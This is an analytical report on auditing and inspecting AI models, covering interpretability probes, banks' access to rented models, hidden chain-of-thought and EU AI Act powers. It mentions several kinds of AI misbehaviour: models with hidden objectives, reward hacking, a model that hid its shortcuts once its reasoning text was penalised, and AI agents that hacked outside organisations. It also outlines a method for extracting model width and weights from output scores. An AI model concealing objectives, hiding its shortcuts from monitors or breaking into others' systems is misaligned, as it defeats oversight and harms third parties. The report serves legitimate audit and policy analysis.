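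Anthropic already bases some of its product monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic's team has full access to its own models and helped invent several of these methods, so an outside auditor with less access and less time is unlikely to do better.

Simple probes take much less compute to run. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reported that its probes could detect reward hacking from activations in real time and at scale. That may well be true of the kinds of hacking it studied, but the lie-detection results are a reason to ask how well such probes work on kinds they weren't trained on. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in its probes performing well.

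The tools also change quickly, so a law that named a particular one would soon be out of date. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a recent method for listing the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. The original averages its measurements over many positions in a text, including some noisy enough to corrupt the result, and the new version discards most of those. An auditor who used the original might have reached different conclusions with the new version.

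### Which demands auditors can meet now

Without access to a model's weights, auditors can measure how its decisions differ between groups and how often changing one detail flips a decision. They need enough queries and some assurance that the answers are genuine. A regulator who wants only these measurements has little reason to demand the weights, and would do better to ask for a large query allowance and the right to test through ordinary accounts.

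Auditors can also use a detector to look for a specific behavior if they have good examples of it. This requires access to the model's activations, perhaps from only one layer, and the vendor can run the analysis on its own machines. The auditor has to validate the detector again for each model and each variety of the behavior, so a rule should require those validation results along with the detector's score.

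Vendors could meet demands for training data and training records without any new science. In the auditing game and the case of the Russian answers, these materials were at least as useful as the activations. If a vendor refuses to let an auditor search them, the reason is secrecy, privacy or cost.

No one can yet reliably certify that a model has no hidden objective, or that it will not deceive anyone in a new situation. An auditor with the best current tools may find a hidden objective, and the finding is useful if she can confirm it by other means. But finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective when the same kind of search usually misses objectives that researchers planted.

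With enough paired tests, an auditor can tell the refused loan applicant whether the model tends to treat people of her religion differently. Decoded activations might suggest what the model was representing when it handled her application, but nobody can yet turn them into a complete explanation of the bank's refusal that a court could check for accuracy.

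## What a business that rents a model may see

A bank that rents its loan model can see less than most of the auditors in those experiments. It gets what the vendor's interface returns and whatever else it negotiated in its contract, but it has to answer to applicants and supervisors for the model's decisions.

### What the bank holds

Suppose the bank also lets the model take actions. The model can look up account histories, order a credit report and send the refusal letter, each time by making a request, known as a tool call, to other software. Developers call a system that takes such steps by itself an agent.

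Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence that an AI system leaves behind by how quickly it disappears. Applied to the rented loan model, a shortened version looks like this:

| Evidence | How long it lasts | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Often less than one request | The vendor, if it set up recording beforehand |
| The complete text the model received | Until the request ends, unless someone logs it | The bank, for the parts its own software assembled; the vendor |
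| Logs of requests and answers | As long as someone keeps them | The bank and the vendor, each for its own logs |
| Documents the model looked up | Until someone edits or deletes them | The bank |
| Records of tool calls | As long as the bank keeps them | The bank |
| Weights | As long as the vendor keeps that version | The vendor |
| Training data and training records | Longest of all | The vendor |

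Most of the evidence the bank can reach is soon gone, and the vendor holds what lasts. A bank that may have to investigate a decision later therefore has to start keeping records before anything goes wrong, most importantly the complete text of each request.

### After a harmful decision

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case, the rented financial assistant that steers clients toward a fraudulent product eventually triggers an unauthorized transaction. The firm copies the document store before anyone can edit it and exports its logs with timestamps and hashes, short codes that no longer match if someone alters a file. It then replays conversations and finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behavior by itself. The checks on transactions had run as configured.

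The firm has narrowed down the causes but can't confirm that the fault lies in the model, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun give its finding medium confidence. They give high confidence to the vendor's finding, which traces the behavior to poisoned training examples, and low confidence to the regulator's, because the vendor has since updated the model. The incident is imaginary, and nobody has yet tried the procedure on a collection of real ones.

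If an applicant disputed a loan refusal, the bank could confirm that the model received the correct income, that the prompt never mentioned religion, and that the model's own tool call triggered the refusal letter. Paired tests could reveal a general bias, but the bank could not show whether religion changed this applicant's result or where in training the bias arose.

Rerunning her application wouldn't settle the matter, because the software may pick words partly at random. If the original chance of refusal was 52 per cent, a rerun would end in approval almost half the time. The vendor may also have changed the model since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a timestamped record that outsiders can verify and that links an answer to the exact model, settings and documents used to produce it. Without one, the bank has to trust the vendor that the model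 version named in its log produced the answer.

The EU's AI Act will make some of these records more common. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For lending, these duties have been postponed to December 2027. The logs will help the bank reconstruct the model's inputs and outputs, but not how the model got from one to the other.

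### What American supervisors expect

American bank supervisors have told banks since 2011 to understand the models they buy. Their guidance from that year, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7, said banks should require vendors to supply evidence of how they had designed and tested their products. The supervisors accepted that a bank might not see the code, in which case it should rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the outputs) and on comparisons with other models. They also told banks to plan for a vendor withdrawing its product.

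The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. It still recommends that a bank understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and keep checking the model's results against actual outcomes. It notes that the bank may not receive the "underlying code, data, or methodology" that it would have for its own models. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

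A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore applies to an XGBoost credit model that the bank buys from a vendor, but not to a language model that it rents to make the same decision, even though the language model is much harder to examine. The bank's general risk management still has to cover the language model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of these concerns by themselves.

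The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and a third agency. The OCC also withdrew older documents, including its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models. It said the agencies would ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may look at, and suggests that controls should depend on how much damage a failure could do, regardless of how sophisticated the model is. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that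 a bank may consider a system's explainability when it rates the risk, and may adapt its checks when it relies on a model that a vendor keeps updating. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, but it says a bank's legal obligations stay the same even when opacity makes an outcome harder to explain.

None of these documents entitles the bank to anything from the vendor, but they may strengthen its bargaining position. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that federal supervisors now ask about AI and vendor risk in every routine examination. A bank that expects such questions has a reason to put them to the vendor first. Supervisors can also examine some of a bank's suppliers directly under the Bank Service Company Act, but the Act does not give the bank that power.

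In September 2026, the agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers, which technology companies considered too discouraging. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a bank could accept a supplier that may not share certain requested information if the bank decides that other factors make up for it. This could weaken the bank's position in negotiations, because a supplier that doesn't want to answer a question could cite the provision. The bank would remain liable for what the supplier does on its behalf.

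On the same day, regulators said they wanted more oversight of the companies that run banks' core systems, partly because these companies sometimes tell banks little and disrupt the banks' checks on them (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). A small bank that can't get answers from its main software supplier is unlikely to get more from a leading AI company.

### Audit rights in European contracts

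European law gives a bank a stronger position. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. Its definition of a technology service is broad enough to cover a model that a vendor provides over the internet.

The strongest clauses, in Article 30, apply when the service supports a "critical or important" function, which could well include automated lending but probably not an assistant that drafts internal emails. For such functions, the contract must give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The vendor must cooperate fully and report developments that could materially affect its service.

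The bank must obtain these clauses, and it cannot use a vendor for critical functions if the vendor refuses them. Vendors that want European banks as customers therefore have a commercial reason to agree. DORA also lets European authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

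It is less clear whether a right to audit the supplier extends to the inside of its model. The word "unrestricted" supports the bank's case for access, and DORA also says that other contract terms must not impede the right. But the right exists so that the bank can monitor the supplier's performance, and the article mentions copies of relevant documents, not models. If an audit would affect other customers' rights, the parties may agree on a different form of assurance. The detailed rules also let banks share an audit or use certificates, although a bank can't rely on certificates alone indefinitely for a critical function. In practice, an audit could cover a vendor's security and backups without examining how the model treats loan applicants.

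To show an auditor the activations from an old refusal, the vendor would have to run the application again on the old version of the model, which is more like an experiment than an inspection. Training a probe to look for traces of religion in those activations would be even further from an inspection. DORA's duty to cooperate might cover such work, but a vendor could reasonably argue that it doesn't.

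The audit right is best read as covering the logs of the bank's own requests, records of changes to the model, and relevant test reports. A bank that also wants experiments would be wise to put them in the contract, for example by requiring the vendor to keep old versions for a year and rerun a set number of disputed cases on them.

### The vendor's paperwork

Article 13 of the AI Act also requires vendors to provide high-risk systems with instructions that allow customers to interpret the output. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and logging, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so this clause doesn't require vendors to add such features to systems that lack them. Article 13 won't apply to lending systems until December 2027.

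A bank benefits from Article 13 if it buys a finished loan-screening product. If it builds its own on a general model, the bank becomes the provider of the high-risk system and has to write the instructions, which requires information from the model's vendor. Article 25 will require the bank and the vendor to agree in writing on the information, "technical access" and other help the bank needs to comply. "Technical access" could include access to activations, but the term doesn't specify how much access is necessary.

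Article 53 of the EU AI Act already requires vendors of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. This must include at least the model's architecture, its number of parameters, the formats and maximum length of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include weights, activations or reasoning text, and vendors may protect trade secrets. A bank can use the documents to decide whether the model suits its purpose, but not to find out why the model refused a particular applicant.

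Participants in a 2024 discussion in Singapore wanted much the same kind of information for businesses that deploy models. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024) records their view that full disclosure of source code isn't feasible, because of trade secrets, and wouldn't be meaningful to most readers. They pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin correctly for many years without fully understanding how it works. The comparison supports providing good instructions and warnings. It is less convincing for loans, because a refused applicant, unlike a patient whose aspirin failed, has a legal right to reasons.

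### Reasoning that customers pay for but cannot read

The leading vendors don't show ordinary customers the original chain of thought, though it would seem easier to share than activations because anyone can read it.

OpenAI does not return the reasoning text of its current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but customers pay for it at the same rate as the visible answer. A response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and customers can see how many it used. They can also request a summary of the reasoning, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization with OpenAI.

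If the bank tells OpenAI not to store its conversations, OpenAI sends the bank the model's reasoning in encrypted form. The bank can't read this copy, but it can send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it.

Anthropic used to show customers more of its models' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, returned its reasoning in full. When Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4 that May, it said that only about 5 per cent of thought processes were long enough to need shortening. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, as it stood in October 2025, told developers who needed the full text from Claude 4 models to contact the sales team. By July 2026, Anthropic was telling customers that the text they saw was never the raw chain of thought. Customers receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, with either a summary or no readable text.

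McCanna, a user of Anthropic's programming tool, describes in *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* how he opened the tool's logs to read the model's reasoning and found a 600-character code instead of text. He writes that the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement. If so, a large bank may be able to buy access that a smaller customer can't.

Google took a similar approach with its Gemini models. By late 2025 it offered optional summaries and an encrypted "thought signature" that customers could return with later requests.

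A summary is a poor substitute for the original reasoning when a bank investigates a loan decision. Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary, so the bank reads one model's account of how another explained its decision. In the loan experiment, the original reasoning usually didn't mention religion, and a summary can easily omit the few mentions it did contain.

The encrypted copy could be more valuable because it preserves the original reasoning. The bank holds the copy and the vendor holds the key, so together they could open the record of a disputed case if the vendor still had the key. A contract could require this. But the bank can't simply take the copy to an outside auditor, because OpenAI's system drops the reasoning if another organization submits it. Since GPT-6.2, it also drops the reasoning if someone edits an earlier part of the conversation, so an auditor can't correct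 a figure in the applicant's credit report, keep the old reasoning, and see whether the answer changes.

Vendors also restrict access to output probabilities. According to OpenAI's guide from late 2025, GPT-5.2 provided them only with reasoning switched off, and customers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's standard interface did not offer probabilities in 2025, while Google offered them for some models.

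The bank loses less than it might think by not seeing the model's word probabilities. Once a model has reasoned its way to a refusal, the word "refuse" may have a probability close to 100 per cent, even if a second attempt would have led to an approval. To find out how close the decision was, the bank can run the same application through the model 100 times and count the refusals. This costs more but doesn't require the vendor's permission.

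### Copying by distillation

Vendors give several reasons for withholding this information. Of these, preventing distillation best explains the rules on reasoning text. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. OpenAI removes reasoning from altered or transferred conversations and describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation".

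A vendor that returned full reasoning to every customer would give competitors cheap training material. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues took an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Its score on a set of difficult competition maths problems rose from 27 to 57 per cent, with some help from a technique that made it produce longer reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips.

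The researchers in the same experiment chose their 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, so the result doesn't show that giving an auditor the same number of transcripts would be dangerous. An auditor could easily need that many, but a thousand transcripts about debt-to-income ratios would mostly teach a competitor's model to assess loans. The fear of distillation therefore justifies withholding reasoning from anyone who can ask the model anything, but it is a weak reason to withhold the reasoning behind a few hundred refusals from a bank that has agreed to keep it confidential.

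When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it gave a different reason for hiding the chain of thought, alongside user experience and "competitive advantage". It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of misbehavior, which works only if the model can write freely. If customers could read every line, OpenAI would have to train the model to be polite and follow its content rules there too. When Google accidentally penalized reasoning text, its model kept taking shortcuts but mentioned them less, which shows why a vendor might avoid such training.

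This argument is stronger than it first appears because it doesn't depend on the vendor's profits. It applies mainly to text that customers see every day. Letting an auditor read old transcripts doesn't change how the model writes unless the vendor then trains it on the auditor's complaints, and a contract could forbid that.

### Trade secrets and output probabilities

Trade secrecy covers more than reasoning. The way output probabilities give away a model's size, for example, is simple enough to follow. The last layer takes the final activation, a list of *h* numbers that engineers call *x*, and multiplies it by a table of weights *W* to get a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

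scores = *W* × *x*

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the scores can vary in at most *h* independent ways because *x* has only *h* numbers. An outsider who collects more than *h* complete lists of scores can find *h*, the model's width, by counting the independent directions among them. The width is a good clue to the model's size.

Carlini and colleagues used this method in 2024 on two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $20, they also recovered the table *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They needed scores for the entire vocabulary, and worked them out by using a feature that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces.

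A bank would need only the probabilities of "approve" and "refuse", not 100,000 scores or a way to shift the probabilities. Those two numbers would reveal very little about the model's width, so the attack is a good reason to restrict the feature rather than abolish it.

Trade secrecy is also a weaker objection to confidential disclosure than to publication, because companies routinely share secrets with suppliers and auditors under confidentiality agreements. However, a vendor can supervise confidential access for ten large banks, but hardly for 100,000 customers, some of whom will be competitors using another name.

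### Stolen weights and other people's data

Anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without paying and remove its safeguards, and no contract could undo that. This is a strong reason not to send copies to banks, many of which have weaker security than an AI company. It does not rule out experiments on the vendor's machines, because the weights would remain there.

A vendor can release a probe's results while blocking transfers large enough to contain the model, because the results are much smaller. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, while a probe's results for 1,000 applications fit into a few kilobytes. In 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Each new means of access is still a potential security weakness, and the vendor has to pay staff to build and monitor it.

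Privacy is a good reason to keep the bank out of the vendor's general logs, which cover other customers, and out of the training data, which may contain personal information about people who have never dealt with either company. Participants in the Singapore discussion recorded by Chen also worried that hackers could use detailed disclosures to reconstruct training data. But privacy hardly explains why the bank can't see the model's reasoning about the bank's own applicant. The model worked from the bank's prompt and documents. It could in principle repeat personal information memorized in training, but it could also do that in its visible answer.

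Each of these reasons supports some limit on access, but none justifies refusing to help with an individual disputed case. The vendor could decrypt the reasoning, rerun the application and report the result under a confidentiality agreement. The remaining obstacle is cost, because an engineer might spend days on a single refused loan. A vendor with many customers has little reason to offer this help unless customers pay for it or insist on it.

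### Downloading the model instead

A bank can avoid these negotiations by using an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, so the bank has white-box access to it.

Having its own copy of the model solves several of the bank's problems in investigating a decision. The vendor can't change or withdraw the copy, and the bank can store a hash of the weights next to each answer, which gives it much of the version record that Dehghantanha and Homayoun want. The bank can also read output probabilities and the full chain of thought. If an applicant complains three months later, it can run her application through the same model again and examine the activations, though the results may differ slightly on other hardware.

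A bank that wants to keep a model's reasoning as evidence has to plan to save it separately. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, puts its reasoning in a separate "analysis" channel, and OpenAI instructs developers to drop most of that text from the conversation once the model has given its final answer.

Saving all the activations would waste storage. The 655 million numbers that Llama 3 70B produces for a 1,000-token application take up about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 10,000 applications a month would fill 13 terabytes. Saving the exact text, settings and model version takes far less space, and the activations can be recomputed for the few cases that anyone disputes.

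Open weights don't usually come with the training data, so the bank may still be unable to find out where a bias came from. It might even get less documentation than it would with a closed model, because the AI Act exempts vendors of open-source models from the documentation duty to customers, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Under this exemption, the bank could have no right to a description of the training data.

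The bank also has to run, secure and test the model, which the vendor used to do. The model will usually be less capable than the best closed ones. Above all, the bank has to interpret what it finds inside the model. It could train a probe for religion or use a published tool that turns activations into text, but the probe might fail on unfamiliar cases and the tool sometimes invents details. Few banks employ people who can tell when that has happened. A bank without such people would learn more from a few thousand paired tests, which it can run just as well on a rented model.

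## The European Commission's power to open a model

A European bank that builds its loan system on a rented model can't make the vendor open the model, but it can complain to the European Commission, which can. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, order a vendor to give inspectors access to a model, and fine a vendor that refuses. These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including non-European companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

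### From a letter to a fine

The AI Act spreads the procedure over four articles:

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand the documents that the act makes vendors keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance |
| Structured dialogue | 91 to 93 | Discuss the vendor's tests and safeguards before taking a further step |
| Access decision | 92 | Order the vendor to open the model by a set date |
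| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require the vendor to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The dialogue is optional, and a vendor can't insist on it. If the vendor offers commitments while discussing corrective measures, the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter.

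The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model for two purposes. The office can check whether the vendor is complying with the act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most powerful models, especially after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The article doesn't say that the office must request information before investigating these risks. For either purpose, the office must consult a board of national representatives.

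The Commission's list of systemic risks, which Fortune (2026) quotes, includes chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A model that treats people differently by religion in millions of decisions could conceivably fall into the last category. An applicant refused a loan still has to rely on the GDPR and, perhaps, Article 86, because a single refusal would not count as a systemic risk.

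The Commission can fine a vendor for refusing access or giving misleading information even if the model turns out to be harmless. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the vendor's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A vendor with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore risk up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million would risk up to €15 million. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. That period restarts whenever it takes a step such as requesting information, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time the case spends in court.

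### What an access order can cover

The AI Act gives little detail on what "access" means. It mentions APIs (the interfaces through which software sends a model its inputs), "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code. The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on August 10, 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began.

Each access decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The components can include the source code, the weights, and the infrastructure on which the vendor runs the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using the model, which would be enough to run probes and ablations on the loan model. With access to the infrastructure, an evaluator could check that she is testing the model that customers use.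 The vendor in Goyal and colleagues' cheating experiment would have found it harder to fool her than an evaluator who saw only the answers.

The regulation says that access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The words "but is not limited to" come just before that phrase, so access could go beyond what employees have.

Training data isn't on the list, although it was probably the most useful material in Anthropic's auditing game. The Commission could reach it through the clause on employees, since some of the vendor's staff can presumably search the data. A vendor might object that Article 92 covers access to the model, not its training data. The Commission could then request the data under Article 91 as information it needs to check compliance, but it would probably receive a description or a sample rather than a searchable copy.

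Much of the rest deals with vendors that formally grant access but obstruct its use. Vendors may not impose technical or other limits that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and the Commission can set minimum speeds. A paired test on 2,500 loan applications takes 5,000 queries, which would take about five weeks if the interface answered one query every ten minutes.

The Commission can also require the vendor to switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the vendor could prepare its model for the test questions, as Casper and colleagues warned. The final text has only the word "disable", while the draft would have let the Commission make vendors "disable and remove" such logging, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act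 procedure rules*.

### How much access is too much

The regulation's proportionality test requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities may also request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it.

Neither rule specifies which kind of access suits which question. The experiments on auditing suggest that the Commission would have trouble justifying a demand for the weights just to measure a difference in approval rates, but would have a much better reason to demand the activations and training records if it were searching for a hidden objective. Because the useful layers vary from model to model, the Commission may not know what access is appropriate until it has started. It could begin with narrow access and issue a second decision if it needs more, but this would take longer.

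A vendor that considers an order excessive can challenge it in the EU's General Court. The challenge doesn't suspend the order unless the court says so.

### Experts and secrets

The Commission can find outside experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and any earlier work for the Commission. It must also consider contracts with the vendor in question or any other over at least the previous 12 months. None of these disqualifies an expert automatically. A vendor can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

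The rule on contracts makes it hard to choose experts, because the people who know most about testing advanced models often learned it by working for vendors or for companies that vendors hire. Apollo Research, for example, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The Commission loses many of the best candidates if it weighs such contracts heavily, but if it gives them little weight, a vendor's regular tester may end up checking that vendor on the Commission's behalf.

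Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their information security before appointing them. Once the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine, it may disclose business secrets from its file only under set conditions, and it can make a company justify its secrecy claims document by document. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the material as not secret. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the owner a week to object. SCHUFA's blanket reply that its factors and weights were trade secrets would not be enough under these rules.

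The vendor has a right to see the evidence against it, which may include secrets that a competitor or customer supplied. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted file on the vendor's behalf. If any of them go to work for the vendor or a competitor within three years of the investigation ending, they must tell the Commission. The vendor has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, and its answer may be up to 50 pages long.

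Before any of this, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look suggests that the vendor has broken the act.

### The first four months

Before August 2, the Commission had access to a model only if its developer agreed to give it. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that OpenAI had offered access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage.

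The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents vendors in the EU. Mätzler writes that the "simple request for information" was more complicated than its title suggests. Vendors of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on general-purpose models, such as the bank.

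The Commission asked vendors how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not send them to every vendor, because it was already in close contact with some. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many vendors had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none. Euractiv reports that if a vendor ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and that the vendor can be fined if it ignores that one too.

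In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, said the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. It isn't clear whether the requests linked to these incidents were new or the August ones, because the subjects Virkkunen listed in October (security, outside evaluation and monitoring) were much the same as in August. She also said that some Chinese companies had received requests, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026).

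The Commission does not appear to have ordered any vendor to open a model by early December 2026, although it could have done so without announcing it. Four months is a short time, and under the act the Commission is meant to ask for documents first when it checks compliance. If the AI Office still finds the companies' answers insufficient, it will have met the condition for an evaluation.

The Commission needs no order to inspect open-weight models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the JRC, the Commission's research center, are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems. These tests let European staff practice white-box work before they have to do it on a closed model with the vendor's lawyers present.

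### Models that never leave the company

The incidents also showed that it is unclear which models the Commission can inspect. The act's duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a vendor places a model on the EU market. According to OpenAI, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in its incident (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such models (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

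Recital 97 of the act says that a model doesn't count as placed on the market if the vendor uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that a research model fits this description. The Commission could reply that a model that breaks into another company's systems is no longer purely internal, or that a model that helps build the next product is essential to it. Andrš thinks companies can't assume their unreleased models are exempt.

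Vendors usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, and the Commission would most want employee-level access to those. On the narrow reading, its power covers only models on the market, so the Commission could not order a vendor to open an internal model. It could still ask how the vendor tested a model's predecessors or contained its agents, if a model on the market shares the same safeguards.

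### Teams inside the laboratories

Hungary wants the EU to go further. In October 2026 its government published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), the experts would take part while a company is still developing and testing a model, assess the risks, and be able to slow or stop development if they judged the model too dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, defended the proposal in Brussels on December 1. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for outside experts to take part in development and testing too, but Tanács argued that companies' voluntary promises aren't enough.

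The Commission can already demand the same access as an employee, so the proposal would mainly change how long access lasts and when the Commission can intervene. An Article 92 decision covers access for one evaluation with stated objectives, and Article 93 lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model but not halt a training run. A power to stop development would almost certainly need new legislation. It would also be hard to use against a laboratory in San Francisco, because the EU's main leverage over an American company is access to the European market, and a company that doesn't mind releasing a model late in Europe could refuse to admit the team.

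The AI Office is considering a less drastic version. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation. The call uses this term for arrangements that give qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a vendor's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun such schemes on their own terms.

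In its invitation, the AI Office asks about terms that a contract between a vendor and an evaluator could get wrong. It asks whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that exist only inside the company, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. It also asks who settles a dispute if evaluators want to widen the assessment halfway through, on what grounds the vendor may redact or delay a report, and whether the report must reveal that a redaction affects its conclusions. Other questions cover who should grade the evaluators, how to count experience that confidentiality agreements hide, and whether individuals should rotate or wait before taking a job with the vendor.

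The workshop creates no duties. But vendors must use sound methods to assess systemic risks, and those that want to avoid an access decision have reason to follow the AI Office's view of which methods are sound. If the AI Office came to treat embedded evaluation as normal for the most capable models, it could make the practice close to compulsory without a new law.

### Forty people in the safety unit

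The AI Office has few people who know how to inspect a model. It employs more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That would help them check how a vendor guards its weights, but it doesn't necessarily equip them to interpret a model's activations.

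Pay makes recruitment harder. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at a low rate, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The office nevertheless hired people from Google and from Britain's AI Security Institute. The post of lead scientific adviser was vacant at the time of the article, but the AI Office has since filled it, according to Mätzler.

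Forty people could plausibly run a few good evaluations a year with outside help, but they could not keep up with every release by every vendor. Virkkunen said in October that some models had become so powerful that evaluating them was increasingly difficult and required highly skilled people and enough time. The AI Office would also have to learn each vendor's systems from scratch.

### Whose machines, and who is watching

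Vendors have more reason to fear theft when they give the Commission access than when they give it to a bank. A copy of the weights on a government server would attract foreign intelligence services, and the vendor could do nothing to protect it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely receive the weights of a proprietary model. The regulation lets the Commission request "access to model weights" but does not specify whether a copy may leave the vendor's premises.

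The Commission would rarely need to take a copy of the weights, since inspectors can work on the vendor's own machines. But working there makes the power to switch off logging harder to use, because the vendor may need the same logs that reveal the inspectors' questions to detect an intruder copying the weights. The regulation limits the power with the phrase "to the extent necessary", which leaves the parties to settle the details. They would probably let the vendor record how much data leaves its systems but hide what the inspectors type.

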